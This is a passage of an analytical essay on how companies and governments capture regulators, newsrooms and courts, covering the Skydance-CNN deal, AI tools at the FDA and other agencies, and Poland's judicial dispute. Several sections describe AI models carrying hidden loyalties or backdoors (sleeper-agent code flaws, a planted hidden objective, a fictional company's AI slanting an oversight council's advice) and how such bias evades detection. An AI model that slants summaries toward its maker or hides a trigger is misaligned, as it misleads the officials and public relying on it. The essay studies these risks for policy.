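The settlement creates a News Editorial Independence Board, and KSAT's *CNN now has a new owner* (2026) describes how it will work. Five active or retired journalists, each with at least ten years' experience, will write editorial principles, settle disputes between newsroom staff and management, and monitor ethical standards. Skydance's board of directors, chaired by Ellison, appoints the journalists, and they report to it. The company had 180 days to set up the new board, so it didn't have to do so before the November midterm elections.

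The board has much the same weakness as the Gujarat auditors, because the company it watches picks its members. Bonta defended the arrangement in NPR's *California Attorney General Bonta says states made demands in Paramount-Warner deal* (2026), saying that the settlement sets standards for members, that an auditor will monitor compliance and that the states can go back to court. He added that no government will have any input into the board. That is an advantage, because a state official who chose the members would gain influence over the news. Letting the two newsrooms elect some members would have kept the government out without letting the company fill every seat.

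Several states were unhappy with the settlement. Connecticut had wanted the company to sell both CNN and CBS News, and Colorado and Washington joined the settlement but refused to endorse its terms on the editorial board. Jessica González of Free Press, a group that campaigns against media consolidation, called the board fake and the company's promises unenforceable. "Unenforceable" goes too far, since a court can enforce the settlement, but a court can count 30 films more easily than it can decide whether an editor dropped a story for a bad reason.

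Ellison has promised that the CNN and CBS newsrooms will both be "completely editorially independent". He says he has not discussed coverage with any political leader, beyond saying the company wants to be in the business of truth and trust. Mark Thompson, who has led CNN since 2023 and previously ran the BBC and *The New York Times*, stayed as its editor-in-chief, a role separate from CBS, and told staff he expected to keep the same responsibilities. Ellison also has a commercial reason not to interfere in CNN's coverage, because viewers who distrust it can change the channel.

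In Besley and Prat's model, the merger reduces the number of independent outlets by one, which matters less for Americans who also read newspapers and websites than for those who rely on television. The owner's other interests may matter more. Oracle sells to the federal government and depends on rules about chips and data centres, so officials have many ways to reward or punish the family without mentioning CNN. But Warner was also a large company with business in Washington, and it didn't depend on one family's fortune.

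The Ellisons' interests also extend to AI. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years. A CNN investigation that led to stricter limits on AI training could therefore cost the Ellisons money, even if no politician cared about it.

There is already some evidence of change at CBS. Ellison hired Bari Weiss, who founded the opinion and news site *The Free Press* (unconnected with the campaign group of the same name), as editor-in-chief, and she dismissed several veteran staff. In December 2025 she held back a *60 Minutes* report hours before it was due to air. The report was about Venezuelan migrants whom the government had sent to a prison in El Salvador. Its correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, called the decision political. Weiss said the story needed more reporting, and CBS broadcast it in January with added statements from the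 government. A four-week delay is much less serious than suppression, but it shows that an editor the owner chose can stop a finished report.

There is not yet enough evidence to support the fears about CNN. By early December, its new owner had held it for only two months. The president had barred its reporters from the White House shortly before the sale, which suggests that its coverage had not become friendly in anticipation. A good test would be to compare CNN's transcripts with those of networks that did not change hands, as Martin and McCrain did for Sinclair. This would require months of broadcasts and could miss stories that reporters never proposed.

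### AI companies as distributors and customers

The Ellisons also have some influence over a large social network. NPR reports that Trump arranged for Larry Ellison to have a controlling stake in TikTok's American business. Oracle itself owns 15%, the same as each of two other lead investors, but it also hosts the system that recommends videos.

Several frontier AI developers own major platforms or share an owner with one. Google owns YouTube and its search engine, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's xAI shares an owner with X, formerly Twitter. A platform owner can reduce the audience for a story without controlling the outlet that wrote it. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023, after Parliament passed a law that would have made it pay publishers. The ban covered friendly and hostile outlets alike, so it is evidence of Meta's power over distribution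 but not of political bias.

Some owners of technology companies have personally bought newspapers. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, owns *The Washington Post*. In October 2024 he stopped the paper from endorsing a presidential candidate, and about 250,000 readers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions within days. He later told its opinion section to defend personal liberties and free markets. These decisions show an owner steering the opinion pages, but they aren't evidence that he interfered with reporting. The cancellations also show that readers can make decisions expensive for an owner who makes them openly.

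AI companies also pay publishers for the right to use their articles to train models and answer users' questions. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Each deal brings in about 1% of the publisher's revenue or less a year. No published evidence suggests that the payments have kept publishers from criticizing the companies, and the *Journal* has continued to publish stories that embarrass OpenAI.

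If publishers come to depend on these fees, AI developers could use them to discourage unwelcome coverage. In the earlier example, a developer stood to lose $200 million if an alarming test result delayed a launch. If silencing an outlet cost $10 million, the developer could silence twenty for the same amount. Secret payments of that size would be risky, but a licence is a legal way to send money to a publisher, and the developer can decline to renew it without giving a reason. A publisher that gets 1% of its income from a licence can ignore the risk of losing it, but one that gets 20% might start to avoid certain stories without being asked.

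Publishers are safer if they have several AI customers, just as an auditor is safer with several clients. *The New York Times* licenses its articles to Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using them. A local paper with a single AI licence and falling advertising income would find it much harder to sue an AI company.

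## When AI systems do the reviewing and informing

An AI company that pays a newspaper still depends on editors to decide what to print. It has more direct influence when people ask its chatbot about the news, because it trained the system that answers. Similarly, when a regulator uses a company's model to read safety files, officials still sign the decision, but the model shapes what they know.

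### A safety file, step by step

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025. In May 2026 it began connecting a new version to a platform that combines more than 40 of its data systems. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, expected Elsa to become the main way to access that data, according to the FDA (2026). Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026) reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools.

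The FDA's AI tool, Elsa, first ran on Anthropic's Claude and later moved to Google's Gemini. Google makes products that the FDA regulates, such as the heart-rhythm app on its Fitbit watches. I know of no evidence that Gemini favours these products, but the overlap raises the question of how anyone would detect such a bias.

Suppose that a company submits 4,000 pages on a new heart monitor, and that the same company supplied the agency's model. The review might go like this:

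1. A search tool picks out passages from the application, earlier submissions and injury reports. The model can't consider a report that the search missed.
2. The model summarises the passages. It decides which of 300 reported faults deserve a sentence and which it can group together as minor.
3. The model compares the file with the agency's rules and drafts questions for the company.
4. A human reviewer reads the summary, checks some of it against the file and decides.

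FDA officials say that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they would not rule it out for the future. That describes step 4 accurately, but when a reviewer reads ten pages instead of 4,000, the model has selected which pages the reviewer sees.

| Where a bias could sit | How it could work | Who could detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The model learns to describe its maker's products favourably, perhaps by accident | The vendor, or auditors with access to the model's internals |
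| Standing instructions | A line tells the model to treat certain risks as minor | Anyone who can read the instructions |
| Search | Some kinds of document rank too low to reach the model | The agency's technical staff |
| Updates | The vendor changes the model after the agency has tested it | The agency, if it repeats its tests |
| The file itself | The applicant chooses wording that the model summarises mildly | A reviewer who reads the original |

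Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) suggests that companies run their submissions through AI before filing, which is a sensible way to catch errors. Without any help from the vendor, a company with access to the agency's model could also try fifty descriptions of a safety problem and file the one that produces the mildest summary.

Ordinary casework would probably not reveal a modest bias. Suppose the model leaves a serious problem out of 2% of its summaries, but out of 6% when the product comes from the company that made the model. In 50 of that company's files, the agency would expect three omissions instead of one. An unbiased model would produce three or more about 8% of the time. The agency would also have to reread every file to count the omissions. It would learn more by running 1,000 old files through the model twice, once under the maker's name and once under another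 company's. It should find about 60 omissions under the maker's name and 20 under the other. This test would miss a bias that depends on the maker's technology rather than its name.

Access to the model's internals also matters. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A regulator that rents a model usually has the same limited access as the fourth team.

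### What agencies and courts have measured

The clearest published error rate comes from the British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers the trial of a tool that summarises asylum interviews. Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts.

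The evaluation found that the tool neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. That is weak reassurance, because the specialists had already removed the bad summaries. A caseworker could catch the errors by checking each summary against the transcript, but that would use up much of the time saved, especially since the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from.

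The Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows whether the errors fall more heavily on some nationalities or languages. Applicants could spot a missing fact more easily than anyone, but they don't see the summary. According to a legal opinion covered by EIN, an immigration-law information service, they apparently aren't told about the AI either.

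The FDA has published less about the accuracy of its AI. Officials report 98% accuracy when AI redacts confidential passages from documents, but that is a different task from judging a drug trial. According to Medical Economics, reviewers said in 2025 that Elsa, the agency's AI assistant, had invented studies, and one told reporters that anything they lacked time to double-check was unreliable. BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* could not establish whether the agency had an effective way to measure Elsa's accuracy. These complaints concern early versions, and today's models are much better. The IRS has a similar gap, and in June 2026 its inspector general told it to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its automated chat tools, according to *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026).

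Courts use AI less heavily. Northwestern University researchers surveyed 502 randomly chosen federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of the respondents had used AI in their judicial work, but fewer than a quarter used it daily or weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). With so few replies, the true shares could be quite different.

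After lawyers noticed errors in a court opinion, federal judge Julien Neals blamed an intern's use of AI and then banned it in his chambers (Bloomberg Government, *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025). In the same year, an academic spotted invented references in a review that the accounting firm Deloitte had written for the Australian government, and the firm repaid part of its fee. Outsiders caught both mistakes because they could read the documents, but they can't read a summary kept inside a regulator's files.

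AI-assisted review also needs experienced staff to check it. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them, according to Athni (2026) in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*. Athni warns that the remaining reviewers may lose the skill to catch errors if they stop working with the original evidence. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had over 1,000 vacancies in November 2026.

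The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has the same problem. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that interns and fellows would replace the very senior people it had lost (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*). FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the commission's staff chatbot runs on an OpenAI model and that the commission has also tested Google's models. Google has agreed to buy electricity from new reactors that need the commission's approval, so a possible supplier of the commission's AI has a stake in its decisions. The chatbot only answers staff questions from the commission's own documents. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) estimates that a more ambitious system, still only proposed, could cut review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%.

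Governments can also influence the choice of model. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in a dispute over surveillance and weapons in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The health department cut off Claude, which one FDA employee called by far the most useful of the AI tools available to staff, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. One employee's preference is poor evidence about which model is better. A court paused Trump's order on 26 March (GSA 2026), but the dispute had already disrupted the tools that the FDA uses to read drug trials.

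### The oversight council that runs on one company's AI

In an 80,000 Hours story about an invented company, Apex AI, the president proposes in 2032 to block Apex's merger with a rival, Paradox. The merged company would have 60% of the computing power for American AI. The oversight council's economic models, which run on Apex systems, predict that blocking the merger would lead to economic collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers tell them it serves the national interest. By 2035, systems from the two companies draft and evaluate most of the council's proposals.

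| Step in the story | Has anyone shown the capability? |
| --- | --- |
| One company supplies the council's analysis and advice | Yes, agencies already buy AI for similar work |
| AI matches human scientists at AI research, and progress speeds up sharply | Partly, since AI does a growing share of this research |
| The systems favour Apex across many kinds of decision | Only in simple laboratory versions |
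| Later systems inherit the loyalty | Only for simple traits |
| Rival models can't detect the bias | No, and it probably requires a large lead over competitors |
| AI advisers win over the public | Only in experiments, usually with a single conversation |

The laboratory versions are quite crude. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 another team found that a second model could pick up a first model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the first had generated, provided both started from the same base model. Neither experiment required a model to work out what would benefit a company in an unfamiliar dispute and then act on it without leaving traces.

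The merger could still go through without any secret loyalty. Apex's economists could choose pessimistic assumptions about China, and the council might have no one able to question them. This is an old way to influence a regulator, and AI makes it easier by producing a detailed forecast faster than an understaffed council can check it.

### Decisions nobody can audit and values that come with the product

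In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe two problems that bear directly on certifying institutions, one of which they call "unauditable authority". A lawyer can question an official under oath, but a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its answer. A model can also make millions of decisions, far more than courts can review, and trade secrecy may keep investigators from examining how it works. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry more about the combination than about any one of these obstacles, since human officials can be opaque too.

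In one respect, models are easier to audit than people. An investigator can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which nobody can do with a caseworker. But this works only if the agency has kept the exact version that made the decision and the vendor allows the test.

The other problem is "normative centralisation", in which decisions about values shift from elected officials to AI developers. Developers write rules about what their models will do, and a government that buys a model gets those rules with it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons was a public example. Anthropic's limits could protect citizens when fewer human officials are left to refuse an order, but they also let a private company restrict what an elected government may do.

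The Pentagon at least knew about the limits and could look for another supplier. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think defaults matter most where the buyer lacks the staff or authority to change them. A small country's welfare office might never notice that its model frames questions about family or religion the way its American developer would.

### Assistants as a source of news

In 2025, 7% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries and territories used AI chatbots for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25. The figures have probably risen since. Also in 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that four leading assistants gave to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources.

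The largest study of AI political persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025). It involved 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with a model trying to change their minds.

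Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive combination shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who disagreed at the start. It worked mainly by making many factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate. However, participants were paid, and in ordinary life people can stop reading.

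Developers control the training, which had the largest effect on persuasiveness. But Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely downloadable model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. A political party could do the same without a developer's permission.

AI persuasion has smaller effects in real elections in some countries. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes experiments in which models argued for actual candidates. In the United States, a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by around 10 points. American voters had probably heard most of the arguments already, which may explain the smaller effect.

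A chatbot can shift users' opinions even when they only want help with writing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people who wrote with a model that favoured one view moved towards that view. These exchanges are private, so rivals can't challenge a slanted answer as they would a slanted front page.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is the best-documented case of a developer changing an AI system's political answers. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change.

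Musk intervened openly in July, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. He called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok instead named low birth rates, one of his frequent concerns. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok and found that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right since May. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, so xAI's control was imprecise. Grok also praised Hitler that month, and xAI apologised.

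Governments can also demand changes. Chinese law requires chatbots to follow the state's political line, and the app that the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings. Newspaper owners have long steered coverage, but a chatbot's owner can change millions of private answers by editing one line.

### Developers as certifiers of users

Developers also judge whether their customers are safe when they decide which requests a model refuses and which organisations may use a stronger version. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, it in effect certified them as trustworthy. Its authority to do this came from owning the model and writing the contract, not from a law.

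Someone has to decide who gets access to a model that can break into hospitals, and the developer knows the model best. But a developer that sells its own security products would gain by refusing a competitor. Suppose two security firms bid for a bank's business, and in a trial the one with access finds 40 serious flaws while the other finds ten. The bank will choose the first even if its staff are no better. A firm that is refused access can complain to the developer but usually has no regulator to appeal to. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an outside appeal would help, as they would with a government licence.

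### Rival models, open weights and better answers

Competition between AI companies gives regulators a fairly cheap safeguard, because an agency can run two companies' models on the same file and send any disagreement to a human. If each model misses 5% of serious problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of them. If half of one model's misses are also misses for the other, both will miss 2.5%. Models learn from similar data, so the benefit is probably smaller than in the first case. According to Clinical Leader (2026), conflicting analyses from Claude and Gemini in one FDA file could also help someone challenge the decision in court.

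With an open-weight model, the agency can run the system on its own computers, keep one version fixed and let auditors examine it. Amsterdam had that kind of control over Slimme Check, a system it developed to flag welfare applications for investigation. City officials dropped it after a series of bias audits, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). Slimme Check was easier to audit than a modern language model because it was much simpler. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that open models still need scarce chips and usually come with less support, and that someone still has to decide whose values to build in.

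Several developers publish rules for how their models should behave. xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions after the May 2025 incident, so in July outsiders could see a new line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. Journalists can test a model's answers against published rules, though the rules don't reveal what the model learned in training. The public can also help write the rules. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite experiments in which representative groups of citizens drafted them, and the resulting models were about as safe as the developer's version and less biased.

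AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims from the model as true and none as false.

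In a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, simple AI verdicts on headlines did not make people better overall at telling true from false, even though the model identified most false headlines correctly. When it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less.

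## Why such control might last

A company that shapes what officials and voters know matters far more if it keeps that position for fifty years than if it loses it in five. One number allows a rough comparison. Let h be the chance that a group's control of an institution ends in any given year. If h stays the same, the chance that control survives T years is

(1 − h)^T

| Yearly chance of ending (h) | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
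| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |

A party with about a one-in-five chance of losing its hold at each four-yearly election has a yearly chance of losing control, h, of roughly 5%. Nobody knows h in advance, and this uncertainty makes long control more likely than it would be if h were known to equal its average estimate. If 5% and 0.5% are equally plausible values of h, control has a 43% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 25% if h is simply set to their average, 2.75%.

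Six arguments suggest that h could be low. Three concern institutions in general and the other three depend on AI.

### Holders who paid for the privilege

Many government programmes that favour an industry don't seem to make its members rich. Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) explains that the first holders of a privilege take the whole gain, because later holders pay full price for the privilege.

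If the sole certifier collects $880 million a year in rent and investors want a 10% return, the right to certify is worth $8.8 billion. The founders receive that sum when they sell, and the buyers then earn an ordinary 10%. A reformer who later opens the market would cost the buyers $8.8 billion, even though they never made an unusual profit, and they would spend almost that much to stop the reform.

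Competition would save customers at least $880 million a year, enough to compensate the owners, so both sides could gain from a deal. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that such deals rarely happen because the owners have no reason to believe a promise of compensation. Once the right is abolished, the owners have nothing left to bargain with, so a legislature that pays in instalments can stop paying.

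Officials can also fall into the trap. Munger quotes a 2017 *New York Times* article in which an Indian source says that a junior engineer's post in a development authority costs 10 million rupees in bribes. Someone who paid that much needs to take bribes to recover the money, and will resist any reform that would end bribery.

Governments can avoid the problem of trust by compensating holders immediately. Dublin did this in part by giving taxi operators new licences to sell, although Kay (2004), in *nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, thinks this only reduced the losses. The argument also applies only to privileges that people can buy. A government that steers a regulator has no shares to lose, and in most countries nobody buys a seat on a court. The argument best fits private certifiers and any AI developer whose share price comes to reflect an expectation that its rivals will stay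 uncertified.

### Losing formal power and buying it back

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, use a mathematical model to explain how a group can lose formal power and still get its way. Each year a small elite and a much larger body of citizens compete for control. The elite wins if

φ × M × u ≥ ω + η

M is the number of people in the elite, u is what each spends on lobbying, bribes or threats, and φ is how much power a dollar buys. Citizens spend nothing because each has too little to gain. Their strength, ω, varies from year to year with how well they organise. η is the extra strength they have in a democracy, and it is zero under elite rule. Whichever side is stronger sets the economic rules for that year and chooses the political system for the next.

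Members of the elite keep spending until another dollar brings only a dollar of expected benefit. Winning is worth the same to them under either system, so they stop at the same chance of winning. Reaching that chance costs more in a democracy, and each member spends an extra

η / (φ × M)

Suppose that the elite is 20 companies, that $1 million buys one unit of power, and that a reform gives citizens 40 more units. If each company then spends another $2 million, the elite also gains 40 units, and the companies are exactly as likely to get their way as before. The reform should have raised h but has left it unchanged. It could even lower h, because a larger η makes democracy more expensive for the elite, which then spends more to escape it.

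Acemoglu and Robinson also consider constitutions that are harder to change than economic rules. Democracy can then survive for a long time while the elite gets the economic rules it wants, even more often than it would if it governed. They call this captured democracy.

Their main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, landowners lost their slaves and faced Black voters, but they kept a system of low-wage plantation labour by stripping Black citizens of the vote, restricting workers' movement and using violence. The example fits the model well, but it can't show how often elites recover in this way.

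The offset is exact only if money works as well in a democracy as under elite rule. If it works less well, the elite recovers only part of what it lost. If a reform makes η so large that spending a little more has no chance of success, the elite may give up and democracy becomes permanent, though whether the elite gives up can depend on what its members expect of one another.

Reformers can also reduce what control is worth. Acemoglu and Robinson point to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and came with the abolition of old privileges and trading monopolies. A government that replaced a captured certifier's board but kept its monopoly would leave $880 million a year to whoever gained control next. Admitting competing certifiers at the same time would remove most of that gain.

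AI could raise φ by making it easier to turn money into work, as Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours. In the model, a higher φ makes the elite more likely to win. But AI should also make it easier for citizens to organise and follow what regulators are doing, an effect the model leaves out.

### Institutions that protect one another

Control can last longer when the captured institutions protect each other, as Montesinos's judges and television channels did in Peru. Suppose a group controls a regulator, a court and a broadcaster, and each has a 10% chance of becoming free in a given year. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one becomes free that year is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the three can only become free together, it is 10%. One free institution may be enough to cause the group trouble, because a free court can open the regulator's files and a free broadcaster can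 report what is in them.

The same link also makes a collapse more complete.

| After ten years | Independent institutions | Institutions that fall together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three still captured | 4% | 35% |
| All three free | 28% | 65% |

A group that ties its institutions together is more likely to either keep them all or lose them all. Fujimori's government, for example, fell soon after a single video aired. The table assumes that a freed institution stays free, which is optimistic when the group still controls the other two.

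### Poland after 2023

Poland is a good test of whether such control lasts, because voters removed the party that had filled its institutions. Law and Justice (PiS) governed from 2015 until December 2023, when a coalition under Donald Tusk took over. The presidency stayed with PiS's allies, first Andrzej Duda and, since August 2025, Karol Nawrocki. Overriding a presidential veto takes a 60% majority, which the coalition doesn't have, as Antena 3's *Președintele Nawrocki respinge prin veto o reformă a magistraturii* (2026) explains.

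The new government took control of state television and radio within days. PiS had created a media council to appoint the broadcasters' managers, and the Constitutional Tribunal, which consisted of PiS-era appointees, had ordered the government not to replace them. The government ignored the order, and the new culture minister bypassed the council by using the state's rights as a shareholder to dismiss the boards. After President Duda vetoed funding for the broadcasters, the minister put them into liquidation. The broadcasting regulator, whose members had started six-year terms in 2022, then withheld licence-fee money from the new management.

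Poland's National Council of the Judiciary nominates judges. Judges chose its 15 judicial members until 2017, when a PiS reform gave that choice to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, according to Wprost's *Przełomowa zapowiedź nowego szefa KRS. W tle decyzja z czasów PiS*. In February 2026, President Nawrocki vetoed the coalition's bill to reform the council, but the old members' terms ended in May and the Sejm elected 15 new ones. Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026) reports that the coalition's parties had nominated 13 of them. PiS thus lost control of the council through the power it had given the Sejm. Judges' associations had endorsed some of the new members, but a future majority could replace them all in the same way.

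One chamber of Poland's Supreme Court hears disciplinary cases against judges and prosecutors, and many of its judges owe their posts to the PiS-era council. In July 2026 the chamber's judges proposed three candidates to lead it, and President Nawrocki chose Maria Szczepaniec, herself one of the disputed appointees (Harper, 2026, *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists*). This comes close to control that renews itself, because earlier appointees propose their own leader and a friendly president makes the choice.

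In early 2026 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had nine judges for its 15 seats, all elected by the Sejm under PiS, according to Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026). In March the new Sejm elected six more. New judges swear an oath to the president, and Nawrocki accepted it from only two. That gave the Tribunal 11 judges, the number it needs for a full bench. His office said it had serious doubts about the procedure for electing the other four, while ministers replied that his role was ceremonial (Anews, *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov’t bypasses president on judge swearing-in*, 2026).

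The four instead took the oath in parliament, addressing it to President Nawrocki, who was absent. Polityka's *Ślubowanie sędziów TK* points out that a PiS-era statute requires the Tribunal's president to assign cases to a judge who has taken the oath. But the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, kept the four off cases, saying he had no information that they had sworn it before Nawrocki.

Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026) reported the election of another judge, Maciej Berek, in September. Berek had been a minister under Tusk, which made it harder for the coalition to present its choices as non-political. Święczkowski said he would admit Berek to cases only once Nawrocki confirmed the oath. Nawrocki's office then wrote that Berek had not taken such an oath, according to UA.News' *Nawrocki says Berek did not take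 oath before president*.

Each man's refusal therefore supported the other's. The stakes were also high, because the Sejm had by then elected eight judges, who would hold a majority of the 15 seats if all of them could sit.

After control of the judicial council changed, it declared in June that Tribunal panels without the new judges were irregular. The Tribunal responded with an order calling that position unlawful, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Krajowa Rada Sądownictwa o nowych sędziach TK* (2026). Outside bodies had no more success. The EU's highest court had ruled in December 2025 that the Tribunal was not independent. In October 2026 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, said that Nawrocki must urgently accept the oaths. It added that judges could take the oath without him if he refused, according to UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without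 Karol Nawrocki*.

On 30 October one of the four excluded judges, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced that she was suspending Święczkowski and his deputy for a month and taking over as the most senior judge. Police took up positions around the building. Nawrocki called it a forcible takeover, while Tusk defended the new judges. Fakti's *EC urges Nawrocki to accept eight new judges elected by Polish parliament* found that the two sides did not agree on how to settle who led the Tribunal.

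Poland supports the argument about mutual protection better than Acemoglu and Robinson's. PiS's appointees survived mostly through formal power, such as fixed terms, vetoes and the oath, rather than by spending more on influence. Some of this protection was new, since voters elected Nawrocki in 2025, well after they had removed PiS from government.

Fixed terms also show why a constant h can mislead. The judicial council was almost impossible to dislodge for years and then changed hands in three days. The Tribunal's judges serve for nine years, so PiS's influence there could outlast several governments. But if PiS never regains the presidency or a majority in the Sejm, it can't replace those judges when they leave.

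### When nobody is left to refuse

Both sides at the Tribunal still needed people to register cases, guard doors and pay salaries, and any of those people could have refused. Hadshar worries that AI will do the work of officials and court staff who might have opposed a power grab, and that AI systems may have no good way to report wrongdoing.

Suppose that 200 people in a captured agency know it is hiding dangerous test results, and that each has a 1% chance a year of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is 87%. If AI does most of the agency's work and only ten people know, the chance falls to 10%. In reality, one leak may encourage other people to speak or frighten them into silence, and exposure doesn't always end control. Replacing reporters with AI would lower the risk further, since a leak achieves little if nobody has time to check it.

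AI can also make refusal more reliable. An AI agent that follows the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would refuse an illegal order in every office where it works, whereas each human official has to find the courage to refuse. Investigators could also search the agent's records. But whoever controls the agent's training and instructions decides whether it refuses, so the agent protects the public only if that person can't change them alone.

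Keeping people in certain posts is a simpler protection. Under California's rule, only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary, so someone who can object sees each of these denials. Licensing rules can raise a profession's pay above what competition would allow, but they can also preserve its members' ability to say no. A reformer who abolishes them to lower prices may therefore also remove a check on power.

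### Institutions that stop needing people

Control could also last without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human participation. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. A loss of human influence in one area can spread to others, for example when companies that employ few people use their profits to influence legislation.

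AI could make certifying institutions less dependent on public trust. Today, a regulator that people distrust struggles because it relies on companies to report honestly and on staff to carry out its decisions. If AI systems collected the evidence and enforced the rulings, and AI companies paid for all of it, distrust would hinder the regulator much less.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme scenario in which governments exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data because they want growth and fear falling behind China. Government backing also makes it cheaper for these companies to raise money. They buy up suppliers and customers, and the exemptions come to cover more and more of the economy. Ordinary regulators could then lose most of their importance while keeping all their legal powers, without anyone having to capture them.

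Carvalho's deeper worry is that the rich would stop depending on everyone else. European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because unrest threatened their factories. With advanced robots, a family that owns a car factory could switch it to making machines that grow the family's food and run its household. The family would pay no wages and sell nothing, leaving the state little to tax. Carvalho calls this a tail risk (an unlikely but catastrophic outcome) and doesn't estimate its probability.

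If advanced AI is cheap to build and run, the leading developers would have much less power over everyone else. Carvalho thought DeepSeek had made this much more likely by releasing its R1 model in January 2025. But profits might still go to a few companies that sell AI applications, and cheap AI would not make the rich need workers again.

The better response to that problem is to act while people still have leverage. States that live on oil revenue already need less from their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive the loss of mutual dependence between state and citizens if they are strong when that loss begins. But oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so they are only a partial guide to a state that doesn't.

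### Rules that never wear out

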